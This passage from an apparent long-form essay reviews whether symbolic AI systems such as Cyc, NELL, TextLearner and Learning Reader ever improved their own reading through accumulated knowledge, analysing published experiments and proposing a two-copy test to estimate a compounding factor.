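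*A Road Map to Strong Intelligence* (2020) objects that a system couldn't learn from books until people had given it the equivalent of a high school education. The paper estimates that this would take at least a year, and that reading every book would take at least another. These durations are guesses, and language models have since acquired most of their basic knowledge from text rather than from teachers. But the objection would still apply to a system like the one Lenat proposed, which would need a large hand-built store of common sense before it could read.

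### Mitchell's case for reading the web

Tom Mitchell, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who worked on NELL, was more hopeful about a machine that would keep getting better at learning. His talk *Raising a Computer* uses results up to November 2014. In it, he argued that "raising" a computer over many years, with some human guidance, is a good path to strong AI, and that raising one to read the web could bring "disruptive" progress. He thought researchers won't really understand intelligence until they build machines that learn many different things in a planned order and become better learners as they go. He said he was placing half of his bets on this approach and half on brain imaging.

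Two sentences in the talk illustrate why reading might matter so much: "Mary caught the butterfly with the net" and "Mary caught the butterfly with the spots". People know that a net is for catching things and that spots are markings, so they understand that Mary had the net and the butterfly had the spots. As with Bar-Hillel's box in the pen, the words alone don't determine the meaning. Mitchell seems to have meant that a system could get this knowledge from the web, and that each improvement in its understanding would let it use more of the web.

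His plan relied on abilities that reinforce one another. NELL would first learn to recognise categories and relations in text. It would then look for rules in what it had learned and use them to infer facts it hadn't read. One such rule, with a confidence of 0.93, is that an athlete who plays for a team plays that team's sport. Finally, NELL would add new relations to its ontology, such as which rivers flow through which cities, so that it could collect facts it previously couldn't represent.

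These abilities could affect k in different ways. Suppose NELL knows 25 players on an ice hockey team but doesn't yet know the team's sport. When it learns that the team plays hockey, it can use the rule to infer 25 new facts at once, one for each player. But those facts may not lead to any others. New relations seem more likely to sustain growth, because they let NELL learn from sentences it had previously passed over. In the depletion model, they add to the supply of facts still to learn.

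Mitchell also listed what NELL lacked, including a deep understanding of individual sentences, a sense of time, goals, knowledge of its own skill levels, and experience of anything other than language. People were also still correcting it, with an average of 2.4 pieces of feedback per category or relation per month. Even this small number of corrections can have lasting effects. The talk gives a plausible account of how reading might build on itself, but it doesn't define "disruptive" or estimate how much learning one thing would speed up learning the next. Without such an estimate, we can't tell from its list of abilities whether k is above or below 1.

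### Estimating k for a real system

An experimenter could estimate k with a variant of the two-copy test for compounding. The experimenter removes from one copy 10,000 randomly chosen facts that it learned by reading, along with anything it derived from them, instead of resetting it to its seed. Both copies then read the same new documents. The experimenter counts the correct new facts each copy has found, excluding any removed facts that the reduced copy relearned, and divides the difference between the two counts by 10,000.

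Neither copy should use its new facts until the count is finished. Otherwise the experimenter will also count facts that the new ones led to, and k covers only one generation. The experimenter also has to decide in advance what counts as a separate fact, because Bar-Hillel's example of the eight chairs showed that a program could turn one observation into any number of trivial facts.

The result may still be too imprecise to be useful. Suppose the full copy extracts 50,000 statements and the reduced copy 38,000, and people check 1,000 random statements from each and find 80 percent correct in both cases. The estimates are then 40,000 correct facts for the full copy and 30,400 for the reduced one, so k is 0.96. But with samples of that size, the 95 percent margin of error is about plus or minus 0.16. The true value could be 0.80, which would only multiply the seed by five, or 1.12, which would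 produce a chain reaction.

Removing a small sample can also make k look too low. If several stored facts support the same pattern, the system can lose one of them and still use the pattern. Removing half the facts, or all but the seed, might show a much larger effect. The experimenter could then estimate the exponent a by comparing copies of the system with stores of different sizes. If doubling the store raises the number of correct facts gained per thousand documents from 1,000 to 1,200, then a is about 0.26 on those documents. It would probably be lower in normal running, because the easy facts run out as the store grows. The experimenter would therefore have to repeat the measurement as the system worked through its text, and record how long each round took.

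## Did Cyc reach the point where it could learn by reading?

Nobody has published a value of k for Cyc, although Lenat built it to start this kind of chain reaction. In 1995, Lenat wrote that a million hand-made axioms would be a "critical mass" that let the system collect further knowledge from text. The evidence on whether this happened consists of his forecasts, some measurements of how fast people could add knowledge, and a few experiments in which Cyc gathered facts from documents. Cyc's existing knowledge helped in some of those experiments, but none showed that Cyc got better at reading because of what it had read.

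### Priming the pump

According to *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), Cyc's developers originally allowed about ten years for each stage of Lenat's plan: manual entry, then language, then discovery. They called the first stage "priming the pump".

Lenat chose to have people type in tens of millions of facts, rules and stories. The alternative he considered in 1989 was to work out which instincts and drives humans are born with, build them into a machine with a body, and let it play, bump into walls and go to kindergarten. Cyc had about half a million entries by then. He expected about 5 million by mid-1990 and about 50 million by the end of 1994, around the time of the crossover. His tongue-in-cheek answer to the question of when machines would learn was "September 1, 1994," because the project had begun in September 1984 with a ten-year schedule.

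These forecasts required manual entry to become about a hundred times faster, because all of this growth was supposed to happen before learning from text took over. Cyc's staff had added roughly 100,000 entries a year up to 1989. They would have had to add about 3 million a year to reach 5 million by mid-1990, and about 10 million a year to reach 50 million by the end of 1994.

Cyc didn't reach that point. By 1995, after a hundred person-years of work, people had entered about 1 million axioms, and Cyc had inferred and stored millions more. Lenat argued that the exact number was unimportant, because a good knowledge base needs few axioms. For example, Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and one general statement that unrelated occupations rarely go together replaced up to a million statements such as "Surgeons are rarely masons." This is a fair reason not to judge Cyc by its size, but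 it doesn't explain why the project missed its date for the crossover to learning by reading. In the same article, Lenat wrote that the project was still "moving toward the transition point" and that he had high hopes for the next ten years.

### Cheaper facts are not the same as reading

Lenat did have some evidence in 1989 that Cyc was getting easier to extend as it grew. His team insisted on building complex ideas out of simpler ones, so nobody could enter the idea of laying eggs in water until Cyc had entries for eggs and water. This made the work slow at first, but as the knowledge base grew, the simpler ideas people needed were more often already there, and each new fact took less work to enter. Cyc also suggested values when people copied and edited entries, and it flagged conflicts and gaps.

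Lenat gave no figures for this saving, but it is plausible. Someone who wants to add a fact about toads can reuse the work a colleague did for frogs. But a person still has to think of the fact, decide that it is true and write it in Cyc's formal language. Without people doing this, the knowledge base would have stopped growing, however easy it had become to use.

Cheaper manual entry even makes the crossover harder to reach, because reading has to become cheaper than manual entry. Suppose a fact costs $10 to enter by hand and $40 to get from text, including the cost of correcting errors. If a larger knowledge base halves both costs, to $5 and $20, reading is still four times as expensive. The cost of reading has to fall by a larger proportion than the cost of manual entry, and Lenat's evidence was only about manual entry.

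### Smith's objection

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, also criticized Lenat and Feigenbaum's plan in a long review, "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia" (1991). Smith argued that they had jumped from broad intuitions about knowledge to detailed plans for a program without working out what lay between, such as how a stored statement comes to mean anything. He held that meaning depends on context and use. For example, whether "The shop is two streets away" is true depends on where the speaker is standing. People can use an encyclopedia because they already live in the world it describes, a connection that a program containing only the encyclopedia would lack.

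Smith also thought that the Cyc team had underestimated how hard it is to decide what kinds of things exist. The philosopher Jack Copeland took up this complaint in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997). Cyc treated a substance such as gold as the set of all pieces of gold. But in mathematics, a set is defined by its members. If all the gold in the universe vanished except Copeland's gold teeth, Cyc's definition would make gold identical to the set of his gold teeth. Copeland predicted that such shortcuts would do little harm in a small knowledge base and more as it grew. If he was right, Cyc's growth would have made it less reliable just when Lenat expected it to start learning quickly.

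Lenat and Feigenbaum replied to Smith in the same volume of the journal. They regarded Cyc as an experiment and thought building a large system would settle more than further argument about its foundations. They also needed only a theory of time or substance that handled everyday cases, not a perfect one. Lenat had written in 1989 that Cyc couldn't easily reason about certain exotic sets of moments between three and four in the afternoon, but that most people can't either.

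The AI pioneer John McCarthy thought the two sides were closer than the tone of the review suggested. His note *Conciliating approaches to AI* (1990) pointed to recent changes in Cyc. The developers had begun to assign statements to explicit contexts, so Cyc could hold both that vampires have sharp teeth in fiction and that there are no vampires in reality. This partly answered Smith's point about context, but a system reading new text still has to work out which context each sentence belongs to, which is often the hard part.

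Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha gave Cyc a 50 to 60 percent chance of success, and said that a failure might reveal whether something was wrong with the symbolic approach to AI. Copeland replied that Cyc might fail simply because the task was so hard, in which case researchers would learn very little.

### Helping people to add knowledge

By 2005, Cyc's developers thought it knew enough to help with its own growth. In *Knowledge Begets Knowledge*, Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues described several tools that made adding knowledge faster or easier for people with little training. One was a set of plain English forms, whose entries Cyc converted into its formal language. Experts on terrorism used the forms to enter half a million statements about attacks around the world, although many were wrong.

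Another tool came closer to reading. It went through web pages about a type of thing, such as cafés, and listed the nouns that Cyc classed as things a café might sell. A person then picked the correct ones. The tool needed Cyc's rules about what kinds of things can be sold, and an English dictionary linked to Cyc's concepts.

A third tool looked for general rules in facts already in Cyc. It used facts about 10 relations to produce about 300 rules for people to review.

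| Method | Result per hour of a person's time |
|---|---|
| Filling in forms | 96 statements |
| Choosing from nouns on web pages | 609 suggestions reviewed, 414 accepted |
| Writing rules by hand | 3 rules |
| Reviewing rules proposed by the program | 20 rules reviewed |

Only 7.5 percent of the proposed rules were correct, and another 35 percent needed minor editing. A reviewer therefore found 1.5 correct rules an hour, half as many as an expert could write from scratch. By these figures, the tool saved time only if people also repaired the 7 nearly correct rules found in each hour of review, and if each repair took less than about 16 minutes.

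These results are good evidence that a large knowledge base can make people more productive. They don't show compounding, because every method needed a person to approve or write each addition, and the number of people limited the pace. Witbrock and colleagues wrote that comprehensive common sense would require substantially more knowledge, and left automatic reading to future work.

### Searching the web for facts

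A second 2005 paper did try to get facts from text. Matuszek, Witbrock and colleagues, in *Searching for Common Sense*, built a system that worked in six steps:

1. It chose something Cyc didn't know, such as who founded Palestine Islamic Jihad.
2. It turned the question into search phrases, such as "PIJ founder", and sent them to Google.
3. It looked in the matching sentences for a name or phrase of the right type, in this case a person.
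4. It compared the proposed fact with what Cyc already knew.
5. It wrote the fact out in English and searched for that exact wording, discarding any fact that got no results.
6. It passed the remaining facts to a person, who approved or rejected them.

Cyc's existing knowledge helped at several points. Cyc had three names for the group and two templates for asking about founders, so it could make six search phrases. Another name would have added two more. At the fourth step, Cyc could reject the sculptor Auguste Rodin as a founder because, according to its knowledge base, he had died decades before the group existed.

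The test run covered 134 relations and used about 4,300 searches. It found 1,016 candidate facts, which the system sorted as follows (the paper leaves one unaccounted for):

| What happened to the candidate | Number |
|---|---|
| Cyc already knew it | 384 |
| It contradicted Cyc's knowledge | 4 |
| The second search found no match | 566 |
| It was new and the second search found a match | 61 |

A reviewer judged 32 of the 61 surviving facts to be true, which is a precision of 52 percent. (The paper also gives a total of 77 "novel, correct facts", but this seems to include 45 false statements that the system had rightly rejected.)

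Cyc's common sense filtered out surprisingly few mistakes. After twenty years of manual entry, the knowledge base eliminated 4 candidates by contradicting them, while a simple check for matching text on the web eliminated 566. This comparison understates Cyc's contribution a little, because its knowledge of types had already prevented many absurd candidates at the third step. Even so, 29 false facts got through because nothing in the knowledge base ruled them out.

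The web check was also less accurate than the paper suggests. Matuszek and colleagues reported that it recognised 80 percent of the new, correct facts, based on 32 true facts that passed and 8 that failed. But the 8 came from a sample of only 53 rejected candidates. If the sample was typical, the system rejected about 85 true facts in total, and the check recognised closer to 27 percent. The sample was small, so the number of true facts rejected could be anywhere from about 30 to 140.

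The following year, Shah, Schneider and colleagues applied a similar method to 413 terrorist groups (*Automated Population of Cyc*). The system found 1,045 candidate facts, of which 324 passed the automatic web check. Human reviewers accepted 156 of these, or 48 percent. They judged only whether each fact was a reasonable interpretation of the source, so the share of true facts may have been lower.

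Almost two-thirds of the accepted facts were founding dates, which web pages tend to state in predictable ways. Reviewers accepted only 4 of the 39 facts about where groups were located. Some of the errors show what a program has to know to read even short phrases. The system found a suburb described as "located in Ku Klux Klan country" and took the suburb to be inside the organisation. It also confused groups that shared a name, such as the National Liberation Armies of Bolivia and Colombia. Shared or very common names accounted for 51 of the 168 rejected facts.

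In one case, a web page said that Harendra Debbarma belonged to a group, but the software split his name into two people, Harendra and Debbarma. The system then concluded that five other people called Debbarma were also members. A system that accepted such conclusions without review would have used them in later reading.

Matuszek and colleagues added approved facts to Cyc, but neither paper reports a second run to test whether those facts helped it find more. There was little reason to expect a large effect, because people had chosen the relations and written the search templates. The system could not learn a new way of expressing founding dates by learning when a group was founded. The 2005 paper says that Cyc's original promise, to support humanlike learning from language, "has not yet been fulfilled."

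### TextLearner

One Cyc project, TextLearner, did aim to improve its own reading. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the prototype to find out whether a program could acquire knowledge from text by itself. *Methods of Rule Acquisition in the TextLearner System* (Curtis, Baxter and colleagues, 2009) describes four ways the program used Cyc's knowledge to work out new rules for interpreting English.

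TextLearner could suggest missing senses of words. For example, Cyc's dictionary contained "beer" as a substance but not as something a person can order two of. TextLearner found that Cyc had a separate concept for a serving of beer. It proposed that the countable form of the word refers to a serving, and that the same rule holds for soda, pizza and water.

To understand the noun pair "Bantu word", the system used Cyc's knowledge that every word belongs to some language. It then proposed a rule for any phrase that combines the name of a language with a type of word, so it could also interpret "Bantu verb".

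Cyc could interpret "The heart pumps blood", but in "The heart pumps blood to the lungs" it would ignore "to the lungs". TextLearner looked up what pumping involves and found that pumped fluid must have a destination. It used this fact to build a new template for "pump something to somewhere".

Cyc misread "Angola is a country in Africa that has a long history of violence" as meaning that Angola had rights over a long story about violence. TextLearner kept only what Cyc could prove: that Angola is a country and that it is in Africa. It then generalised these parts into a template for other sentences that begin the same way.

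Lenat's argument depends on this mechanism, in which a fact about the world becomes a reading skill and one fact can produce a rule that applies to many words. TextLearner could use the new dictionary entries for words such as "beer" immediately, but specialists still had to review the rules behind them.

But Curtis and colleagues didn't report how many rules TextLearner learned, how many were correct, or whether it interpreted later documents any better. The Angola example also has the weakness of Clark and Harrison's cell biology program, which could confirm only facts it already contained. The template would work best for identifying countries and their continents, and Cyc already had entries for most countries. The beer and pumping rules look more useful because they could help with sentences about things that weren't in Cyc, but without a test on new documents, nobody can tell how often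 they did. Researchers outside Cycorp, the company that took over Cyc, also used Cyc's contents to build a reading system called Learning Reader.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Cyc

In December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson defended Cyc in a blog post titled "I Heart CYC", part of a debate with Yudkowsky about how AI might develop. Yudkowsky had praised Lenat's earlier program Eurisko, and Hanson replied that Eurisko's admirers should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it, that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson accepted that Cyc's designers might have made poor choices, but said their knowledge base was unmatched in size and scope. If knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, he expected serious AI projects to import it.

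Yudkowsky answered that most of what Cyc contained wasn't knowledge. A symbol named "Surgeon" looks meaningful to an English speaker, but to the program it is just a label. He suggested replacing all the English names with random strings and seeing what the system could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc would be left with a little counting and logic.

The web experiment offers some evidence on this dispute. Cyc could reject Rodin as a founder by comparing two dates and applying a rule that dead people don't found organisations, and this would work whatever the symbols were called. So its contents weren't entirely fake for the purpose of reading. But contradictions of that kind removed only 4 of 1,016 candidates, so this knowledge made little difference. Hanson's expectation about imports also looks wrong, because language models learned a great deal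 of common knowledge from ordinary text without Cyc's hand-made supply.

### How large Cyc became

Cyc kept growing, although its developers did not always count the same things:

| Date | Reported size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | about 0.5 million entries | Lenat |
| 1995 | about 1 million hand-entered axioms | Lenat |
| mid-2004 | more than 2.2 million facts and rules | Witbrock and colleagues |
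| 2005 | more than 3.2 million facts and rules | Matuszek and colleagues |
| 2009 | more than 5 million statements | Curtis and colleagues |
| 2017 | 21 million axioms and rules | University of Mannheim |

The latest estimate, from an essay by Yuxi Liu quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), puts Cyc at about 30 million assertions after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. The number of assertions is still below the 50 million entries that Lenat had forecast for 1994. Copeland gives the initial budget as $50 million.

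We can't tell from a count of statements whether Cyc's faster growth after 2009 was the start of compounding, because the new statements could have come from reading, manual entry, imported databases or Cyc's own inferences. The costs don't suggest a crossover. Between the University of Mannheim's 2017 figures and Liu's, Cyc gained about 9 million statements for about $80 million, or roughly $9 each, compared with an average of about $6 up to 2017. If reading had replaced manual entry, the cost per statement should have dropped sharply. This comparison is rough, because the two estimates come from different sources and the money also paid for work other than adding knowledge.

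Customers' projects still needed additions to the knowledge base. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* described a system that helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for studies. The system required new information to be added to Cyc and a new interface for doctors' questions.

Towards the end of his life, Lenat hoped to combine Cyc with language models, as Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI* notes. In a 2023 paper, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed that Cyc could check language models' output and supply reasons for their answers, while language models could suggest new statements for Cyc. This might have given Cyc a good way to read text, but the ability would have come from the language model, which had acquired it without Cyc's help.

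### Why the loop never got going

One explanation is that Lenat set the threshold too low. A system with 30 million statements may still know too little to read well, just as the students in O'Reilly and colleagues' study gained little from knowledge below a certain level. But in 2005, when Cyc had about a tenth as many statements, its developers announced that it knew enough to begin learning. If the threshold can always be placed just above Cyc's current size, no failure will count against this explanation. To support it, somebody would have to show that Cyc read better as it grew, even if it never read well enough.

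Cyc's representation may also have been poorly suited to learning by reading. To add a sentence, the system had to match every name to the right concept and translate the sentence into an exact formal statement. About half of the facts that passed the automatic checks were wrong or misread. The errors Shah and colleagues described were mundane, such as split names and groups with the same name, and Copeland's puzzles about gold played no visible part. Language models later showed that a system can learn from text without first translating it into formal logic, which makes Cyc's representation look like an unnecessary obstacle, though not necessarily one that was impossible to overcome.

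The published experiments best support a simpler explanation, that the loop never started. People chose what Cyc would look for, wrote its search templates and approved what it found. TextLearner could turn knowledge into reading skills, but its developers published no evidence that the new skills led to more knowledge. Cycorp could have run the two-copy test by giving one copy of TextLearner the 2004 knowledge base and the other the 2009 one. If the copy with the larger knowledge base had learned no more, that would have been evidence against Lenat's theory. Without such a test, Cyc's failure is strong evidence against his forecasts but much weaker evidence about whether knowledge can speed up reading.

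## What did small systems learn from textbooks and stories?

In their web experiments, Cyc's developers searched for particular facts, such as who had founded a group, and ignored everything else on the page. Between about 2007 and 2012, several other research groups gave a program a small number of texts and had it extract as much as it could from each one. In *Steps Towards a 2nd Generation Learning by Reading System*, Forbus, Lockwood and colleagues call such systems narrow and deep, in contrast to broad, shallow systems such as NELL, which collect simple facts from huge numbers of web pages. The deep approach is closer to what Lenat had in mind, because a program that tries to understand a whole text can use what it already knows much more often.

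A small collection also makes the two-copy test easy to run, because one copy of a program could read half of the texts before both copies read the other half. Several of these projects had almost everything they needed to run this test.

### Eighty texts about the heart

*Learning by Reading* (Barker, Agashe and colleagues, 2007) described a prototype that joined existing software from two research groups. The Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California supplied programs for analysing sentences, and the University of Texas at Austin supplied the knowledge base. Other researchers later called the prototype Mobius.

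The program's starting knowledge was a library of about 700 general concepts, such as entering, penetrating, barrier and container. The developers added ten more, including pump and muscle, to help it start learning about the heart. According to the project's web page, *Learning by Reading* (Knowledge Systems Group, UT-Austin), they hoped the knowledge base would help the program understand sentences, which would in turn add to the knowledge base. If this cycle was tight enough, a system might start with only general knowledge and "bootstrap itself to a state of domain expertise".

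Barker and colleagues tested the prototype on roughly 80 short texts about the heart and a few on other subjects, then checked the extracted knowledge by hand. The heart texts were in ordinary English, at about the level of a Wikipedia article. The program stored what it learned as triples, each made of two concepts and the relation between them. The Texas group compared its precision and recall with those of human readers to give later systems a baseline to beat.

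Mulkar, Hobbs and Hovy (2007), in *Learning from Reading Syntactically Complex Biology Texts*, explain the language half of this work with a sentence that describes the heart as a pump supplying blood to the body. Their software handled it in four steps:

1. A parser worked out the grammar of the sentence.
2. Another program turned the result into small logical statements: there is a heart, there is a pump, something supplies something, and so on.
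3. A reasoning program connected these statements and rewrote them as triples.
4. The Texas software matched the triples to concepts it already had and used them to build a model of the heart.

At first this failed because the parser misread the grammar. The logical statements included an act of supplying but not what did the supplying or what it supplied. The Texas software could identify only two of the 12 resulting triples, and it built no model.

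Mulkar and colleagues fixed the problem by writing background rules that a heart is a device, blood is a fluid, and a device can supply a fluid. The program could then assume that the supplying device was the heart and the fluid was the blood. It also had a rule for devices that supply chemicals, but that rule required assuming a chemical that wasn't in the sentence, so the program chose the simpler interpretation. With these connections, the Texas software identified seven concepts and built models of the heart and of supplying. This is a small example of Bar-Hillel's point about the box in the pen, since the program needed facts about hearts and blood before it could understand a sentence about them.

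The three trials below show how much the system depended on its developers:

| Sentences | Help from the developers | Sentences matched to the knowledge base | Sentences that led to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 used to build the system | rules written until all 8 worked | 8 | 7 |
| 17 new ones | about 15 new rules | 16 | 9 |
| 10 more new ones | none | 5 | 2 |

Ten sentences are too few for a reliable score, but the drop is large. Mulkar and colleagues attributed most of the errors to missing grammar rules and missing knowledge of words.

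They also compared results on 22 unseen sentences with and without an enlarged set of background rules. They had written the new rules, which covered 35 new verbs, using 118 sentences about the heart picked from 10 gigabytes of web text. They reported that the rules led to 13 percent more triples, and that the Texas software accepted 15 percent more. Their figures for the individual sentences add up to smaller increases, of about 9 and 12 percent. Either way, the same software got more out of the same sentences when it had more knowledge, although an accepted triple isn't necessarily correct.

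This project has evidence for one half of the loop. For the other half, the program would have had to get its background rules from texts it had read. That doesn't seem far-fetched, because an article on the heart may well say that blood is a fluid. But people found the sentences and wrote the rules, so the comparison measured the value of their work. The Texas researchers later studied how to combine what a program learns from different texts, which a second round would require. In *Knowledge integration across multiple texts*, Kim, Barker and Porter found their method for building one coherent knowledge base out of such pieces "feasible and promising". They evaluated how well the pieces fitted together, but not whether the combined knowledge made the next text easier to read.

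### Learning Reader

*A Prototype System that Learns by Reading Simplified Texts* (Forbus, Riesbeck and colleagues, 2007) describes Learning Reader, a Northwestern University program that started with far more knowledge and read much easier texts. Its initial knowledge base came from ResearchCyc, a version of Cyc for researchers. It read 62 stories, totaling 956 sentences, about the geography, history and current events of the Middle East.

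People first rewrote the stories in simple English, because children learn from simplified language before they move on to harder material. They split long sentences, divided the stories into 186 passages and labelled each passage with a topic such as geography or terrorist attacks. Forbus and colleagues hoped easy, reliable texts would improve the system's comprehension until it could learn from sources like Wikipedia.

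One passage begins "An attack occurred in Al Anbar" and then gives the date of the bombing and the number of soldiers killed, 14. Learning Reader compared the words with a large set of phrase patterns. The pattern for an event that "occurred in" a region matched the first sentence, because the knowledge base listed attacks as events and Al Anbar as a region. The program then searched its knowledge base for an attack that fitted the description. It found none, so it created an entry called Bombing-653 with the date, the place and the 14 deaths. It also identified the attack and the bombing as the same event.

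To find out what the system had learned, Forbus and colleagues used 11 question templates, such as "Where did this event occur?" and "Who is this person?" They filled in the blanks with people, places and events from the stories, which produced a quiz of 871 questions. Learning Reader took the quiz before reading, after reading, and after two kinds of further reasoning that they called rumination:

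| | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Share of answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 87 | 0 | 100% |
| After reading | 320 | 1 | 99.7% |
| After reading and deduction | 434 | 3 | 99.3% |
| After reading, deduction and analogy | 525 | 48 | 90.8% |

The system clearly learned something from the stories. It answered 10 percent of the quiz questions before reading them and 37 percent afterwards, with only one mistake. But a low starting score was likely, because the quiz asked about events such as the Al Anbar bombing that weren't in the knowledge base until the system read about them. The quiz also covered only the stories the system had just read, so it shows that the system accumulated knowledge but not that it got better at learning.

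### Questions after reading

After the system read a passage, a component called the Ruminator went back over it. It first added related facts from the knowledge base, for example that Al Anbar is a province of Iraq. It then generated questions and tried to answer them, storing any answers it found.

Some were standard questions that a journalist would ask about any event, such as who was involved. The others came from comparisons. For example, the Ruminator matched the Al Anbar bombing to a similar attack in Farah, Afghanistan, and generated a question about whether the bombers had used something like a rocket. The system generated 871 standard questions and 1,238 comparison questions from the 186 passages. Some made no sense, such as whether the city of San Antonio was married to Chile, and the system tried to discard these by checking whether the things involved were of the right type.

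Forbus and colleagues tried two policies for which answers to keep. When the Ruminator kept only what it could deduce, the system answered 114 more quiz questions and made only two more mistakes. When it also kept guesses based on analogy, provided they didn't require inventing a new person or thing, the system answered another 91, but 45 of those answers were wrong. That accuracy was higher than they had expected, since nothing checked the guesses, but a system that learned from them would take in nearly as many false statements as true ones.

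Deduction looks much more promising. It added about half as many answers as reading had, with almost no loss of accuracy. But these answers followed from things the system already knew, just as NELL could infer the sport of the 25 hockey players from their team. They would help the system learn more only if they helped it understand further sentences, which the experiment didn't test.

The design gave earlier stories a way to affect later ones. The Ruminator kept questions it couldn't answer and tried them again when a new story arrived, and it could compare a new attack with attacks from previous stories. But in the experiment, Learning Reader read all 62 stories with the Ruminator switched off, and the Ruminator went through them only afterward. Nobody checked whether the system learned more from a story after it had read and ruminated on others. A sufficient test would have been to run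 the system on the stories in several random orders and compare how much it learned from the same story when it came early and when it came late.

Forbus and colleagues' system sometimes learned nonsense, for example that Sudan was a military person. They asked under what conditions a cycle of reading and ruminating would reduce such errors and when it would amplify them, but left this important question to future experiments. Two years later, they described rumination as "purely local" because it considered one story at a time and couldn't detect a misunderstanding by comparing problems across several.

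### Twenty-eight times as many patterns

One Learning Reader experiment measured the effect of giving the system more knowledge of language. The researchers ran it with about 1,000 phrase patterns and again with about 28,000. They wrote only 50 of these by hand, and the system derived the rest from Cyc's knowledge of English.

| Average per story | 1,000 patterns | 28,000 patterns |
|---|---|---|
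| Sentences that yielded a statement, out of 15.4 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Statements extracted | 16.9 | 22.5 |
| Processing time in seconds | 10.8 | 147.7 |

With 28 times as many patterns, the system extracted only a third more statements. In the growth equation dK/dt = cKᵃ, that corresponds to an exponent a of about 0.09, if we count patterns as knowledge and measure learning per story. This probably understates the value of the extra patterns, which might have helped much more with stories on other subjects. The researchers had picked the original 1,000 patterns to suit these stories, while the other 27,000 raised the share of the ontology's relations that the system could recognise from 3 to 13 percent.

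Processing also took nearly 14 times as long, so the system extracted about 1.6 statements per second with the small set and 0.15 with the large one. A system with more knowledge has more possibilities to check, and a loop that gains a little from each page can still slow down if the time per page grows faster than the gains. Two and a half minutes per story hardly mattered for 62 stories but would for millions.

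By 2009, Forbus and colleagues had started on a successor, the Explanation Agent, which was to learn from textbooks. Its material included chapters of a US Navy manual called *Basic Machines*, a book on solar energy and a school textbook on light. Textbooks suit cumulative reading because each chapter relies on earlier ones. But existing knowledge can also interfere with learning. The Navy manual described the wedge as a special kind of inclined plane, but the only wedges in the knowledge base were a golf club and a sandwich. To learn the new meaning, the program would first have to notice that neither of the old ones fitted. The experiments were still in progress, so there were no scores.

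### Learning words as well as facts

Learning Reader could learn about a new bombing, but it couldn't learn new ways to describe bombings. Sergei Nirenburg and his colleagues at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) wanted their system to learn language too. *Learning by Reading by Learning to Read*, by Nirenburg, Oates and English, describes GIBRALTAR, which extracts facts about a topic and also adds unfamiliar words and new concepts to its own resources. GIBRALTAR started with OntoSem, an existing program that used a hand-built lexicon and ontology to work out what sentences mean.

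*Learning by Reading* (2010), UMBC's announcement of a later stage of this work, calls the resulting system a "life-long learner". The system collected texts from the web, analysed them as well as its existing resources allowed, and used those analyses to work out the meanings of words. For example, if it didn't know the word "trawler" but understood most of the other words in sentences about trawlers sailing, carrying crews and catching fish, it could file the word under ships and record what trawlers are for. It should then understand other sentences about trawlers better.

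Learning a new word seems more likely to speed up later learning than learning a new fact, because the word can help the system read every later sentence that contains it. This benefit would shrink over time, because a hand-built lexicon is likely to contain the most common words already, and each new word will tend to appear in fewer sentences than the last. The system could also misclassify a word and then misread every sentence that contains it.

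The UMBC researchers ran a series of experiments, each building on the last, but the improvements mentioned in the announcement were changes to the system's components and methods. The announcement includes no comparison of the analyser with and without the words it had learned on its own, and it describes a fully automatic language learner as a goal still to be pursued.

### Reading by asking what is already true

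By contrast, Clark and Harrison's cell biology program couldn't learn new concepts and skipped words it didn't recognise, but it made heavy use of the facts it already had. As in the earlier mitotic spindle example, it read a sentence by checking whether its knowledge base already contained the same information.

To find a match, the program could try different wordings using about 12 million paraphrase rules, which another system had collected automatically from phrases that occur in similar contexts. When a sentence described the spindle's microtubules as hollow, the program matched everything except "hollow". It treated that word as new information, used ordinary language rules to interpret it as a shape, and proposed adding it to its stored knowledge of those microtubules.

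Clark and Harrison tested this on 10 paragraphs from different websites, 110 sentences in all, about prophase, an early stage of cell division. The program extracted 114 statements, and a biologist judged them:

| | Already in the knowledge base | Partly new | Entirely new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and useful | 22 | 19 | 25 |
| Vague or not useful | 1 | 8 | 38 |
| Incorrect | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share correct and useful | 96% | 70% | 39% |

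The more of a statement was already in the program's knowledge base, the more likely the program was to get the rest right, as Lenat's idea of learning at the fringe predicts. But the first column is weak evidence for this, because those facts had come from people who knew biology. The partly new statements may also have been easier anyway, if the knowledge base covered the main events of prophase and websites describe those most plainly. Clark and Harrison could have checked this by deleting half of the program's facts about prophase and giving it the same paragraphs again.

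Of the 91 statements that contained anything new, 44 (48 percent) were correct and useful. That is close to the share of new facts that reviewers accepted in Cyc's web experiments, but the failures were different. Only one statement was plainly wrong, and most of the other failures were too vague to be worth storing, such as "Something signals". The program also interpreted "the chromosome is seen as" to mean that the chromosome moves, as in "I'll see you to the door", but the resulting statement happened to be true.

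A person had to approve each addition, and Clark and Harrison didn't rerun the program with the approved facts. Adding 44 facts to a knowledge base of about 2,000 axioms would have enlarged it by only about 2 percent, so the effect on prophase texts might have been hard to detect. A better test would have had the program read about prophase and then about the next stage of cell division, which involves many of the same structures.

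### DARPA's Machine Reading Program

DARPA had supported several of these projects on a small scale, including Learning Reader, TextLearner and a second phase of the work on heart texts. In 2009 it began a much larger program. *The DARPA Machine Reading Program* (Strassel, 2010) describes three independent teams building general-purpose reading systems and a fourth preparing tests for them. Strassel wrote that the goal was "nothing less than making the world's natural language corpora available for formal processing". The systems would turn ordinary text into statements that reasoning programs could use.

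The tests consisted of annotated texts, a reasoning program for each reading system to work with, and sets of questions with known answers. *Machine Reading*, a page from UTCS Artificial Intelligence, a University of Texas group that took up the subject in 2009, explains that the systems had to succeed at a task for which the text contained some of the necessary knowledge, but didn't have to capture everything in the text. Testing systems this way avoids a problem with Learning Reader's quiz, whose questions came from the stories the system had just read.

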